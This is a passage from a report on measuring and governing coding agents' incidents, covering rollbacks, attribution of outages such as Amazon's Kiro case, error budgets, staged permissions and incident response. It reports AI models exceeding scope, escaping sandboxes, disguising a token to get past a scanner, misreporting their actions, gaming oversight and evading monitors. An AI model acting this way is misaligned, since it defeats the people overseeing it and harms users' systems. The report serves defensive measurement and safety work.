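A few prolific contributors can distort such comparisons. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of the AI-written ones, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. A team should therefore compare changes that went through the same kind of review and, where possible, changes by the same developer with and without an agent.

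Whether agent or human code is modified more can depend on the area of the code. In one project in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, 17.2% of the lines from supervised agents were later modified, compared with 93.2% of the human lines. In another project, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%. Agents may also work mostly in the easier parts of a codebase. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated rise was 12%, which could be due to chance.

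A fair comparison matches each AI-written change with human changes from the same repository and month that were similar in size and risk and received similar review. The team should report how many AI-written changes had no match. Where agents write 90% of the code, there may be few human changes left to compare, and people may have had a reason to write those by hand. The project's record from before it adopted agents may then be a better baseline, although the project will have changed since.

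### When a rollback shows that detection works

The payments company Stripe deployed its payment services 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments because they failed its checks. That is 18%, several times DX's benchmark for failures, yet paddo reports that the services stayed available more than 99.999% of the time. The checks apparently stopped most bad versions before they did much damage. Without them, Stripe would have had fewer rollbacks and probably more outages. Stripe has not said how many of the 1,100 versions were faulty, so some of the rollbacks may have been false alarms.

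DORA's definition of a failed change covers deployments that require immediate intervention, and teams could disagree on whether an automatic rollback is an intervention. Either choice is workable if the team sticks to it and counts automatic rollbacks separately.

For each rollback, the team should record whether an automatic check, an engineer or a customer found the problem, how long the bad version ran and how many users it reached. If rollbacks rise while harm to users stays level or falls, detection has probably improved. If both rise, the changes have probably become worse. A fall in rollbacks indicates improvement only if the team is still looking for faults as hard as before.

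### Actions with no undo

Some changes cannot be rolled back. paddo lists sent emails, transferred money, mobile apps already on customers' phones and faulty content that other servers have copied. Database changes can be just as final. If an agent removes a column that the previous version of the program reads, restoring that version will not help. It is safer to add the new column, keep both until the new version has proved reliable, and then remove the old one.

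A team can sometimes hold back an agent's changes until someone has reviewed them, so that it can still undo them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, the protective filesystem in the tests described earlier, to do this for files.

When an agent opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS makes a copy and directs the agent's edits there. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, while the user's files stay as they were. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent what the command changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user sees the net changes and either commits them to the real files, which the agent cannot do, or discards them.

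In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, an agent runs a malicious script. The review shows that the script added an attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for login and deleted a security log. If the user discards the session, neither change reaches the real system.

Git could not replace this protection. It does not track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore. Of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, 42% had effects outside the project. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

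Agents do not catch all the damage themselves, so the protection still depends on the user's final review. People who approve prompts without reading them may also approve a long list of changed files without reading it. Zhong and colleagues report that YoloFS slows file operations very little, even with hundreds of snapshots, but they tested their own design.

YoloFS cannot undo what happens when an agent reads a secret, so it blocks access to sensitive files until the user decides whether to allow it. It also does not cover live databases, cloud services or messages sent over the network, which need separate safeguards.

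A filesystem that holds back an agent's changes also affects rollback counts. A discarded session is not a rollback, because its changes never took effect. If it contained a dangerous action, the team should record it as a near miss. Otherwise, a team that starts using such a filesystem could see its rollbacks fall and wrongly conclude that its agents had become more careful.

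## Deciding whether an agent caused an incident and how serious it was

A rollback record shows what a team undid, but not whether an agent was to blame or how much harm resulted. In February and March 2026, Amazon publicly rejected press reports that its AI tools had caused outages. The public evidence doesn't settle either dispute. Much of the disagreement comes from using "caused" for several different claims.

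### Two definitions of an incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that develops shared policy standards, defines an AI incident by its harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, describe it as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

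- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, so near misses count. Financial loss and damage to a company's reputation count as harm to property, and the definition sets no minimum loss.

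Engineers usually open an incident when a service stops, slows down or gives wrong results and someone has to step in, regardless of the cause or whether anyone suffered a loss.

Suppose an agent shuts down one of two database servers. The other server carries the load and no customer notices, but an alarm wakes an engineer, who restarts the first. The engineers would record an incident, but under the OECD's definitions this is a hazard. Now suppose an agent copies someone else's code into a product, violating the code's licence. This is an incident under the OECD's definition because it violates intellectual property rights, but the service runs normally and the engineers have nothing to respond to. A team therefore needs separate fields in its incident records for service disruption and for harm.

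### Four causal questions

The team should first establish whether the agent acted on the affected system. If the agent had its own account, the trace and the system's logs should show this. If the agent did not act on the system, the team should ask whether a person acted on its output, for example by pasting in a command the agent suggested. The system's logs would then show only a human action, so the team has to ask that person or find their conversation with the agent.

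The team can then ask whether the event would still have happened if someone had done the same task without the agent. In the invented case of the deleted orders table, the developer would have searched for old test tables by hand and might have recognised `orders_tmp` as live.

Finally, the team should identify the missing safeguards that let the action through. In the invented case, a rule allowed every database command, and an account had the right to delete live tables. The orders would have survived if either safeguard had been in place or if the agent had not made its mistake. Asking what would have happened otherwise therefore identifies several causes but does not show which mattered most.

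*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. The last cause is the agent's own error, such as misreading a table's name. The earlier causes are contextual factors, such as an unclear request or more access than the task needs, and system factors, such as the model's training or a fault in the harness. Different parties can fix different kinds of causes. For example, an employer can quickly narrow the agent's access, but only the developer can retrain the model.

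The OECD's reporting form also allows for several causes. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the ways an AI system can be connected to an incident. The system can be the direct cause, contribute to the incident, or fail to respond to a problem it should have caught. The connection can also be indirect, for example when a user relies too heavily on the system or an operator configures it incorrectly. The person filing the report selects every option that applies, so a report can include both "operator error" and "direct cause".

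### Three fields for the agent's role

If an incident report has three fields instead of a single one labelled "caused by AI", the team doesn't have to choose whether to attribute the incident to the agent or to the person who configured it.

| Field | Answer "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Agent involved | Before the harm, an agent acted on the affected system, or a person used its code or advice there |
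| Agent contributed | Without the agent's action or output, the harm would not have happened or would have been smaller |
| Agent was the main cause | The agent contributed by making a mistake that a competent engineer with the same request, information and access would probably have avoided |

A row can be "yes" only if the row above it is "yes", and any of the three can be "unknown". Human errors and missing safeguards have their own fields, so finding one does not rule out the agent as a cause. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates an agent's causal role from the outcome in its public catalogue.

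Only events with a "yes" for "agent contributed" belong in a count of AI-related incidents. If the team counted every event that involved an agent, the total would rise as agents were used more, even if they did no harm. The third field is the least reliable because it depends on judging what a competent engineer would do. Two reviewers should fill it in separately, and the team should keep both answers if they disagree.

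### The Cost Explorer outage of December 2025

Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, use a service called Cost Explorer to track their cloud spending. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had interrupted the service for 13 hours in mid-December. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, the report relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

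Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It also said that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action using the misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

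| Field | Financial Times account | Amazon's account | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent involved | Engineers let Kiro make changes | It was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" | Yes |
| Agent contributed | Kiro chose to delete the environment | Any tool could have run into the same problem | Probably |
| Agent was the main cause | A senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without intervention | User error | Unknown |
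| Missing safeguard | Nobody had to review the change | The role was too broad | Access limits and peer review |

Amazon's statement is enough to support the first entry, because it acknowledges that AI tools were involved, even though it calls their involvement a coincidence. The second entry rests mostly on the newspaper's unnamed sources. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Because Amazon sells Kiro, it had a strong reason to deny that claim if it was false. The lack of a denial makes the sources' account more believable but does not prove it.

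A reviewer would need Kiro's trace and the engineer's request to fill in the third entry. Deleting everything was part of the job if the engineer had asked Kiro to rebuild the environment, but a serious misjudgement by the agent if the engineer had asked for a small repair. Amazon's explanation is also incomplete, because broad permissions alone don't explain why the authorisation prompt failed to prevent the outage. Someone may have approved the deletion or switched the prompts off, and these problems would need different fixes.

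The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption that involved an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. Neither statement establishes whether an AI tool contributed to it.

The December outage was plainly an incident in the engineers' sense, but much less clearly one under the OECD's definition, because a spending dashboard is probably not critical infrastructure and nobody has reported a loss. If a customer overspent because the dashboard was down, the loss would count as harm to property. Otherwise, the outage was at most a hazard.

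### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

The second dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports by the Financial Times and CNBC that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week. In one of them, shoppers couldn't check out or access account information and prices for six hours. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

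Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools "in any way" and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its systems for letting an engineer's error have a wider effect than it should have.

According to Amazon, an engineer acted on an agent's output in one of these incidents, so the agent was involved. It probably contributed too. If the engineer had read the wiki directly, they could have made the same mistake, but they might have noticed that the page was old. The OECD's form gives a similar example of overreliance, in which a doctor accepts a wrong treatment suggested by an AI tool. Amazon's explanation that its systems let the error spread belongs in the field for missing safeguards and doesn't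 change the other answers.

The two sides were also partly describing different events. Amazon's denial covers a few outages in one week, whereas the deleted reference concerned a pattern over several months. Amazon's statement that no AI-written code was involved is narrower still, because an agent can delete a live environment without writing any product code. The deletion is ambiguous, since a manager might remove a claim because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. According to IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, the document listed the use of generative AI among the "contributing factors", which is a weaker claim than calling AI the main cause.

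Amazon's response to the outages doesn't show what caused them either. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary extra steps for software changes to about 335 critical retail systems. A company might reasonably take such steps whether people or agents made the mistakes.

### Whether any tool could have done the same

Amazon defended itself in the December case by saying that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or without one. This is a good argument about what to fix, because a role that can delete a live environment is dangerous whoever holds it. Narrowing the role's permissions protects against tired engineers and faulty scripts as well as agents. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that such access needed peer review whether or not AI was involved. Amazon has since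 made peer review mandatory for production access.

It is a much weaker argument about what caused the outage. Someone else could have deleted the environment, but that does not mean anyone would have done so that day. The broad role had presumably existed for some time without causing this outage.

An agent can also make a dangerous permission more likely to cause harm just by making more changes than a person would. Suppose an engineer makes 1,000 changes a year to live systems, and one change in 10,000 is a disastrous deletion. The chance of at least one such deletion in a year is about 10%. If an agent makes 10,000 changes a year with the same care, the chance rises to about 63%, so a permission that was a tolerable risk for the engineer will probably lead to a disastrous deletion within a year.

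Speed also matters, because an agent can do a lot before anyone notices. In one case Anthropic reports from its own staff's use, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the small units in which a computer cluster runs software. An engineer's script can work just as fast, but the engineer has normally written it for that purpose and had a chance to read it before running it.

But an agent might make fewer mistakes per change than a person, which could offset the larger number of changes it makes. To find out, a company would have to compare outages per production change for agents and people who hold the same permissions and do similar work. Amazon has not published such figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Kiro made this kind of outage more likely.

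### Measuring severity

The same mistake can be involved in incidents of very different severity, so a team has to record severity separately from cause. The OECD's reporting form has levels for an incident, a serious incident and a disaster, plus two for hazards. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what counts as serious, but under their draft definition a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to qualify. A long power failure followed by full recovery would not meet that test, though it could still qualify as serious harm to property or communities.

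Companies have their own severity scales. At Amazon, "Sev 1" is the highest level and covers incidents that take down important systems. A severity label helps engineers decide how fast to respond, but they often have to assign it before they know how much harm has occurred. It is safer to record the facts separately and revise the label afterwards.

| | Replit deletion, July 2025 | Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 |
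|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | One customer's project | One service in one region | Checkout, accounts and prices |
| Duration | About a day | 13 hours, or "brief" according to Amazon | Six hours |
| Reversibility | A rollback restored the data | Service resumed | Service resumed |
| Data exposed to outsiders | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| People affected | One customer, with records of about 2,400 people and companies | Unknown | Shoppers, number not reported |

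Duration alone is a poor guide to how serious an outage was, since the shopping site's outage was the shortest of the three and almost certainly the most costly. The number of complaints isn't much better. Amazon received no customer inquiries about Cost Explorer, but some customers may have seen an error and waited instead of contacting the company.

To describe how reversible an incident was, a team should note whether it recovered everything, how long the recovery took and how much recent work it lost. Data exposure is harder to reverse because, although an engineer can replace a leaked password, nobody can undo the disclosure of a customer's medical record. A brief leak can therefore be worse than a day-long outage, even if it never disrupts the service.

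Perset and Aranda allow for a series of minor events that together amount to a serious incident. A team can detect such a series only if it records minor incidents and links those with the same cause. Amazon says its March outages were unrelated. If so, each needs its own severity rating.

### Anthropic's scoring of flagged sessions

A severe outcome does not prove that an agent misbehaved, because users sometimes ask for destructive actions. Anthropic's study of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 therefore used both a harm score from 0 to 10 and an intent score for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

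If a user orders an agent to delete a live table, the harm score is high but the agent did what the user asked. If the agent deletes the same table while tidying up test files, the harm is identical but the intent score is close to zero, so this case is the stronger candidate for "agent was the main cause". One weakness of the harm scale is that it combines extent with reversibility. The Replit deletion would probably score about 7 because it removed records from a live database, even though the customer got them back.

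In the study, unrequested harm counted as serious if its harm score was 7 or more. The rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the classifier. Rates were also lower with the classifier at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

Anthropic's safety system could create this gap even if both types of session are equally safe, by flagging more harmless sessions of one type. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions of each type, 63 in each group contain serious unrequested harm, and the system flags all of those. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate among them is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 classifier-checked sessions, the rate is 2.4%. The system might flag more harmless classifier-checked sessions if, for example, it reacted to dangerous commands that the classifier had already blocked. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each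 type the system flagged.

The comparison was also not randomised. Users could choose how to run their sessions, and the classifier did not become the default until August. Users who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves would have put their most dangerous work in the manual group, making manual approval look worse than it is. Users may also have given the classifier-checked agents longer tasks with more chances to do harm, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

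"Manual approval" may not mean that a person looked at each action. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic does not explain how the study treated these commands.

Without the number of sessions, readers can't tell how much of the gap is due to chance. A difference between 63 and 24 would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 1,000 sessions in each group, but a difference between 6 and 2 easily could with 100 in each. Anthropic also doesn't report checking the model's scores against human judgement.

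The result is consistent with Anthropic's experiment on paid testers, but it adds little independent evidence. A better test would assign users to the two modes at random, draw a random sample of sessions, and have them graded by people who don't know which mode each session used. Despite the study's faults, the two scales are worth copying because a team can apply them to its own incidents.

### Which near misses deserve a record

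Industries such as aviation and healthcare collect reports of near misses because serious accidents are too rare to reveal every weakness. The OECD's definition of a hazard is too broad for this purpose, since it could include almost any dangerous command that a check blocks. Reporting every blocked command would make the important cases hard to find, and many blocks are false alarms.

A near miss deserves its own record if the action would probably have caused serious or irreversible harm and only one safeguard, or luck, prevented it. A score of 7 on Anthropic's harm scale is a reasonable threshold. Less dangerous events also deserve their own record if they keep happening or reveal a kind of failure new to the team. An ordinary log entry is enough for the rest.

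The attempt to kill processes on 2,000 pods easily qualifies as a near miss, because Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Claude's choice of a role with full administrative control for a task that required only read access to billing also qualifies. That choice would have caused no immediate damage, but any later mistake could have affected the entire cloud account. When Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site, the severity depended on what the report contained. If it held confidential data, the team should record the attempt as a near miss, because withdrawing the report later would not undo the exposure.

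Events that were harmless only by luck are harder to find because no check blocked the action. If an agent deletes a live table that turns out to be unused, the deletion may trigger no alarm or complaint. A team can look for such cases by regularly reviewing a sample of the deletions and permission changes that agents completed on production systems. Amazon says it reviews operational errors regardless of their effect on customers, so it can fix problems before they grow.

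The record of a near miss should contain the same causal fields as an incident record, plus what stopped the action and what harm the reviewers think it would have done. The team should keep this estimated harm separate from measured losses. It should also report near misses separately from incidents. Otherwise, a team that started reviewing completed deletions would appear to have more incidents, when it had only started finding events it used to overlook.

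## Using the measurements to widen or withdraw an agent's permissions

After counting an agent's violations, reverts and near misses, a team has to decide what the agent may do next month. If the team waits for a bad week before deciding, the engineers who rely on the agent will argue with those who repaired the damage over whether to switch it off. Teams that run large online services settle a similar argument in advance with an error budget. They agree on an amount of failure and halt risky changes once it is used up.

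### Error budgets for agents

The idea comes from site reliability engineering, a way of running services that Google developed. A team might promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1%, about 43 minutes every 30 days, is the team's budget for downtime. While some budget remains, developers can release new features. Once outages have used it up, the developers stop risky releases and work on reliability until the service is back within its target.

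Downtime is a poor unit for agents because most unauthorised actions cause none. A team can instead budget the number of sessions that contain a mistake. An invented team that runs 2,000 agent sessions a month might do it like this:

1. It limits the budget to one version of the model, in one harness, with one set of permissions and one kind of work. Otherwise a careful agent's record could offset a careless one's.
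2. It lists the actions that must never occur, such as deleting a backup or publishing customer data. Their limit is zero.
3. It sets a limit for mistakes it can fully reverse, such as deleting a test server that a script can rebuild. Ten sessions a month, or 0.5%, might be tolerable.
4. It writes down what follows. After the tenth reversible mistake, a person has to approve every change the agent makes. After a single forbidden action, the agent loses the credential it used, on the same day.
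5. It writes down what would restore the permission: a known cause, a repair, and a test of the repair.

The agent will sometimes use up the budget by chance. If 0.3% of its sessions contain a reversible mistake, the team should expect six a month, but the count will reach ten in about one month in twelve. If the true rate is 1%, the count will reach ten almost every month. A false alarm means some extra approvals, which is a good reason to keep this response mild.

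The separate limit matters because under a single budget of ten, losing a customer database would use up only a tenth of the allowance. But even with a limit of zero, the team may learn that the permissions were too wide only after the data is gone, so blocked attempts at forbidden actions should also trigger a review. Better still, the team can withhold any credential that would make the action possible.

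Claude Code applies a small budget of this kind within each session. When the automatic check refuses an action, Anthropic has the agent look for a safer approach, but after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. At the 0.4% false-positive rate Anthropic measured, a session of 200 harmless calls would average less than one wrong refusal, so 20 would be a strong sign of trouble. But a session of 5,000 harmless calls would average 20, so a limit that doesn't scale with the number of calls will eventually stop any agent that works long enough.

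### How many clean sessions are enough

Suppose an agent has worked for n sessions without once deleting live data. If a share p of its sessions would contain such a deletion, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean sessions, the team can rule out a deletion rate above about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean sessions. If it sees one deletion, it needs about 47,400 sessions in total, and if it sees two, it needs about 63,000.

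Good agents will often fail this test. An agent that deletes live data in 1 of 20,000 sessions, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 sessions without a deletion. Small samples with no incidents, however, prove very little. In the UK institute's July exercise, five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. Even if those runs were independent and the models equally safe, the result rules out only rates above about 7%, which is higher than the 3% observed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

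These figures also assume that the team notices every deletion. If its detector misses 17% of them, the team needs about 36,000 sessions with no detected deletions.

### When old evidence stops counting

Repeated sessions on similar work provide less evidence than the same number of independent sessions. Suppose the 30,000 sessions consist of 300 nightly jobs, each run 100 times. If an agent that handles a job safely once will always handle it safely, the team has tested only 300 cases, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%.

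The correct bound usually lies between these two. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.1, the 30,000 sessions count as about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.11%. A team can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because every session had the same outcome. It should at least publish the number of distinct jobs beside the number of sessions.

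The mix of tasks matters for the same reason. If 29,900 of the sessions repaired tests and 100 altered databases, the bound for database work is 3%.

A new model may behave better or worse than the one it replaces. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's own tests of staying within limits, but worse in the UK institute's simulated attacks. OpenAI judged the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, too unreliable to release. A new harness can also change behaviour even if the model stays the same, for instance by dropping an instruction when it shortens a long conversation.

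Models also change faster than most teams can collect evidence. A team that runs 200 sessions a day needs 150 days to reach 30,000. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, 75 days later, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Most teams will therefore never show from their own records that a current model's rate of catastrophic actions is below 1 in 10,000. They have to rely on access controls for those actions and use their counts for milder, more frequent ones.

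An agent's old record still has some value after an update. Replaying tasks that the old version failed, and narrowing the agent's permissions until new sessions accumulate, is probably more useful than counting old sessions at a reduced weight. Any such weight, such as a tenth of a new session, is a guess.

### Widening permissions in stages

The stages below are an example, and a team would set its own thresholds. "Clean" means the agent did not attempt any forbidden action.

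| Stage | What the agent may do without asking | Evidence the team wants first |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read code and search files | Tests in a disposable copy |
| Edit | Change files on its own branch | 300 clean sessions |
| Deploy | Release reviewed changes that the system can roll back automatically | 3,000 clean sessions, with reversible mistakes within budget |
| Operate | Run a short list of commands on live systems with tested backups | 3,000 clean sessions in which the agent proposed such commands and a person decided |
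| Never | Delete backups or change its own permissions | None, because a person always does this |

The last promotion depends on proposed commands because thousands of tidy edits are weak evidence about how an agent will treat a live database.

Claude Code's automatic mode also separates edits the user can review from actions with lasting effects. Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check because the user can review those edits through version control. The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and changing the agent's own permission settings. When a user turns this mode on, the harness also drops earlier rules that allowed every shell command or script, because a single rule written for convenience could let the agent bypass every stage. Anthropic admits that its list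 of rules to drop is incomplete.

OpenAI also widened internal access to GPT-6 Astra in stages. The model had to pass alignment evaluations, then went through restricted use before the company made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

### A model that lost access and got it back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had not captured.

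In one case, OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it. A count of rollbacks would include the quick repair but not the lasting disclosure.

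In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments, which the program rejoined when it ran. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A check that judged each step separately could have allowed every step.

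OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

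That judgement is open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its pod, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' pods. Both cases were confined to internal machines, so "low" may be fair for the harm done, but a team deciding whether to widen permissions would want to count the login attempts.

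OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. It didn't say how many sessions this covered, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention. The replays are also limited evidence, because the model may not repeat its misbehaviour each time and safeguards designed around known failures may do worse on new ones. The Hugging Face break-in happened in the same month.

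### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation and on telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported its actions.

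GPT-6.1 had also become less likely to abandon hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain finds this persistence difficult to balance against staying within scope. The long-horizon model had the same problem, so a team that widens permissions based only on finished tasks may be favoring agents that are more likely to exceed their scope.

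Some coverage makes the evidence against GPT-6.1 look stronger than it is. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the decision alongside the UK institute's 29.2% attack rate, which is for GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1. OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1's failure rates or the threshold it had to meet, so outsiders cannot check the decision. Still, giving up a planned launch is expensive, so it is more believable that the company enforces some limit.

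GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It therefore still falls short of GPT-6 Astra on one aspect of a problem that stopped GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone make that hard to establish, but they are weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same scores from a model that showed fewer signs of recognising tests.

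OpenAI also suspended training of its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. A paused model produces no sessions to count, so the company had to use tests of the repairs to decide whether to resume. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of agents trying to break out of the research environments found ways to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

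### When the count becomes a target

When a team can lose its agent because of a high incident count, the team has a reason to keep the count low. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

| What people may do | Effect on the figures | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reporting near misses | Fewer near misses at the same risk | Count from logs the team can't edit, and don't charge voluntary reports to the budget |
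| Relabel incidents as user error | Fewer AI-related incidents | Charge the budget whenever the agent contributed, whatever a person also did wrong |
| Leave a bad version running to avoid a rollback | Fewer rollbacks, longer disruption | Measure how long users were affected, and count every kind of repair |
| Run many trivial sessions | A lower violation rate | Divide by sessions that could change a live system |

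A company can relabel an incident in good faith. Amazon called the Cost Explorer outage "user error" and may sincerely believe that. But if its budget had covered only incidents officially attributed to AI, the outage would not have counted against the agent.

Engineers may hesitate to voluntarily report a serious near miss because they could lose a useful tool. The team could respond to such a report by narrowing only the permission involved.

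Audits of randomly chosen sessions show whether the reported figures are believable. Suppose a team reports violations in 0.2% of sessions, and an auditor who reads 300 random sessions finds violations in three. If the reported rate were right, the auditor would find three or more only about 2% of the time, so the team is probably missing or hiding some. The auditor should choose the sessions after they have ended, so that nobody can prepare for the audit.

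People whose results do not depend on the agent should classify events. A security or reliability team could do this, and the agent's owners could dispute a label but not change it.

Agents can distort the figures too. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is meant to show. Developers can cause a similar problem by training a model on the cases they use to test it. OpenAI says that improving performance on its incident-based evaluations did lead to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures. A team that builds tests from its own incidents should keep some of those tests out of training.

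Outside reviewers can examine the monitoring itself. In a pilot earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of these to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, and the session might still have looked clean. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

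## Stopping the agent, restoring the system and finding the cause

When an agent is deleting data, someone has to stop it, repair the damage and keep enough evidence to work out why it happened. An error budget doesn't help with this, because it determines what the agent may do next month. Two cases from 2026 show how difficult the response can be. In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

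### The response in order

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its general guidance on cybersecurity incidents in April 2025, in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. It covers preparation, detection, response and recovery, and advises organisations to share lessons as soon as they find them instead of waiting for the recovery to end. The guidance is not specific to coding agents. For an agent, the steps could run as follows:

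1. Detect the failure. Alarms on the affected systems matter as much as alarms on the agent, because an agent with valid credentials may never trigger a refusal.
2. Name one person in charge, who can stop the agent without asking anyone else.
3. Stop the agent and every sub-agent it started, by pausing or killing their processes from outside the session.
4. Revoke the credentials the agent used and any others it could have read.
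5. Preserve the trace, the affected system's logs and the agent's machine before anyone rebuilds them.
6. Restore the service from a copy that the agent could not have altered.
7. Verify the restored data against a source outside the damaged system, such as payment records.
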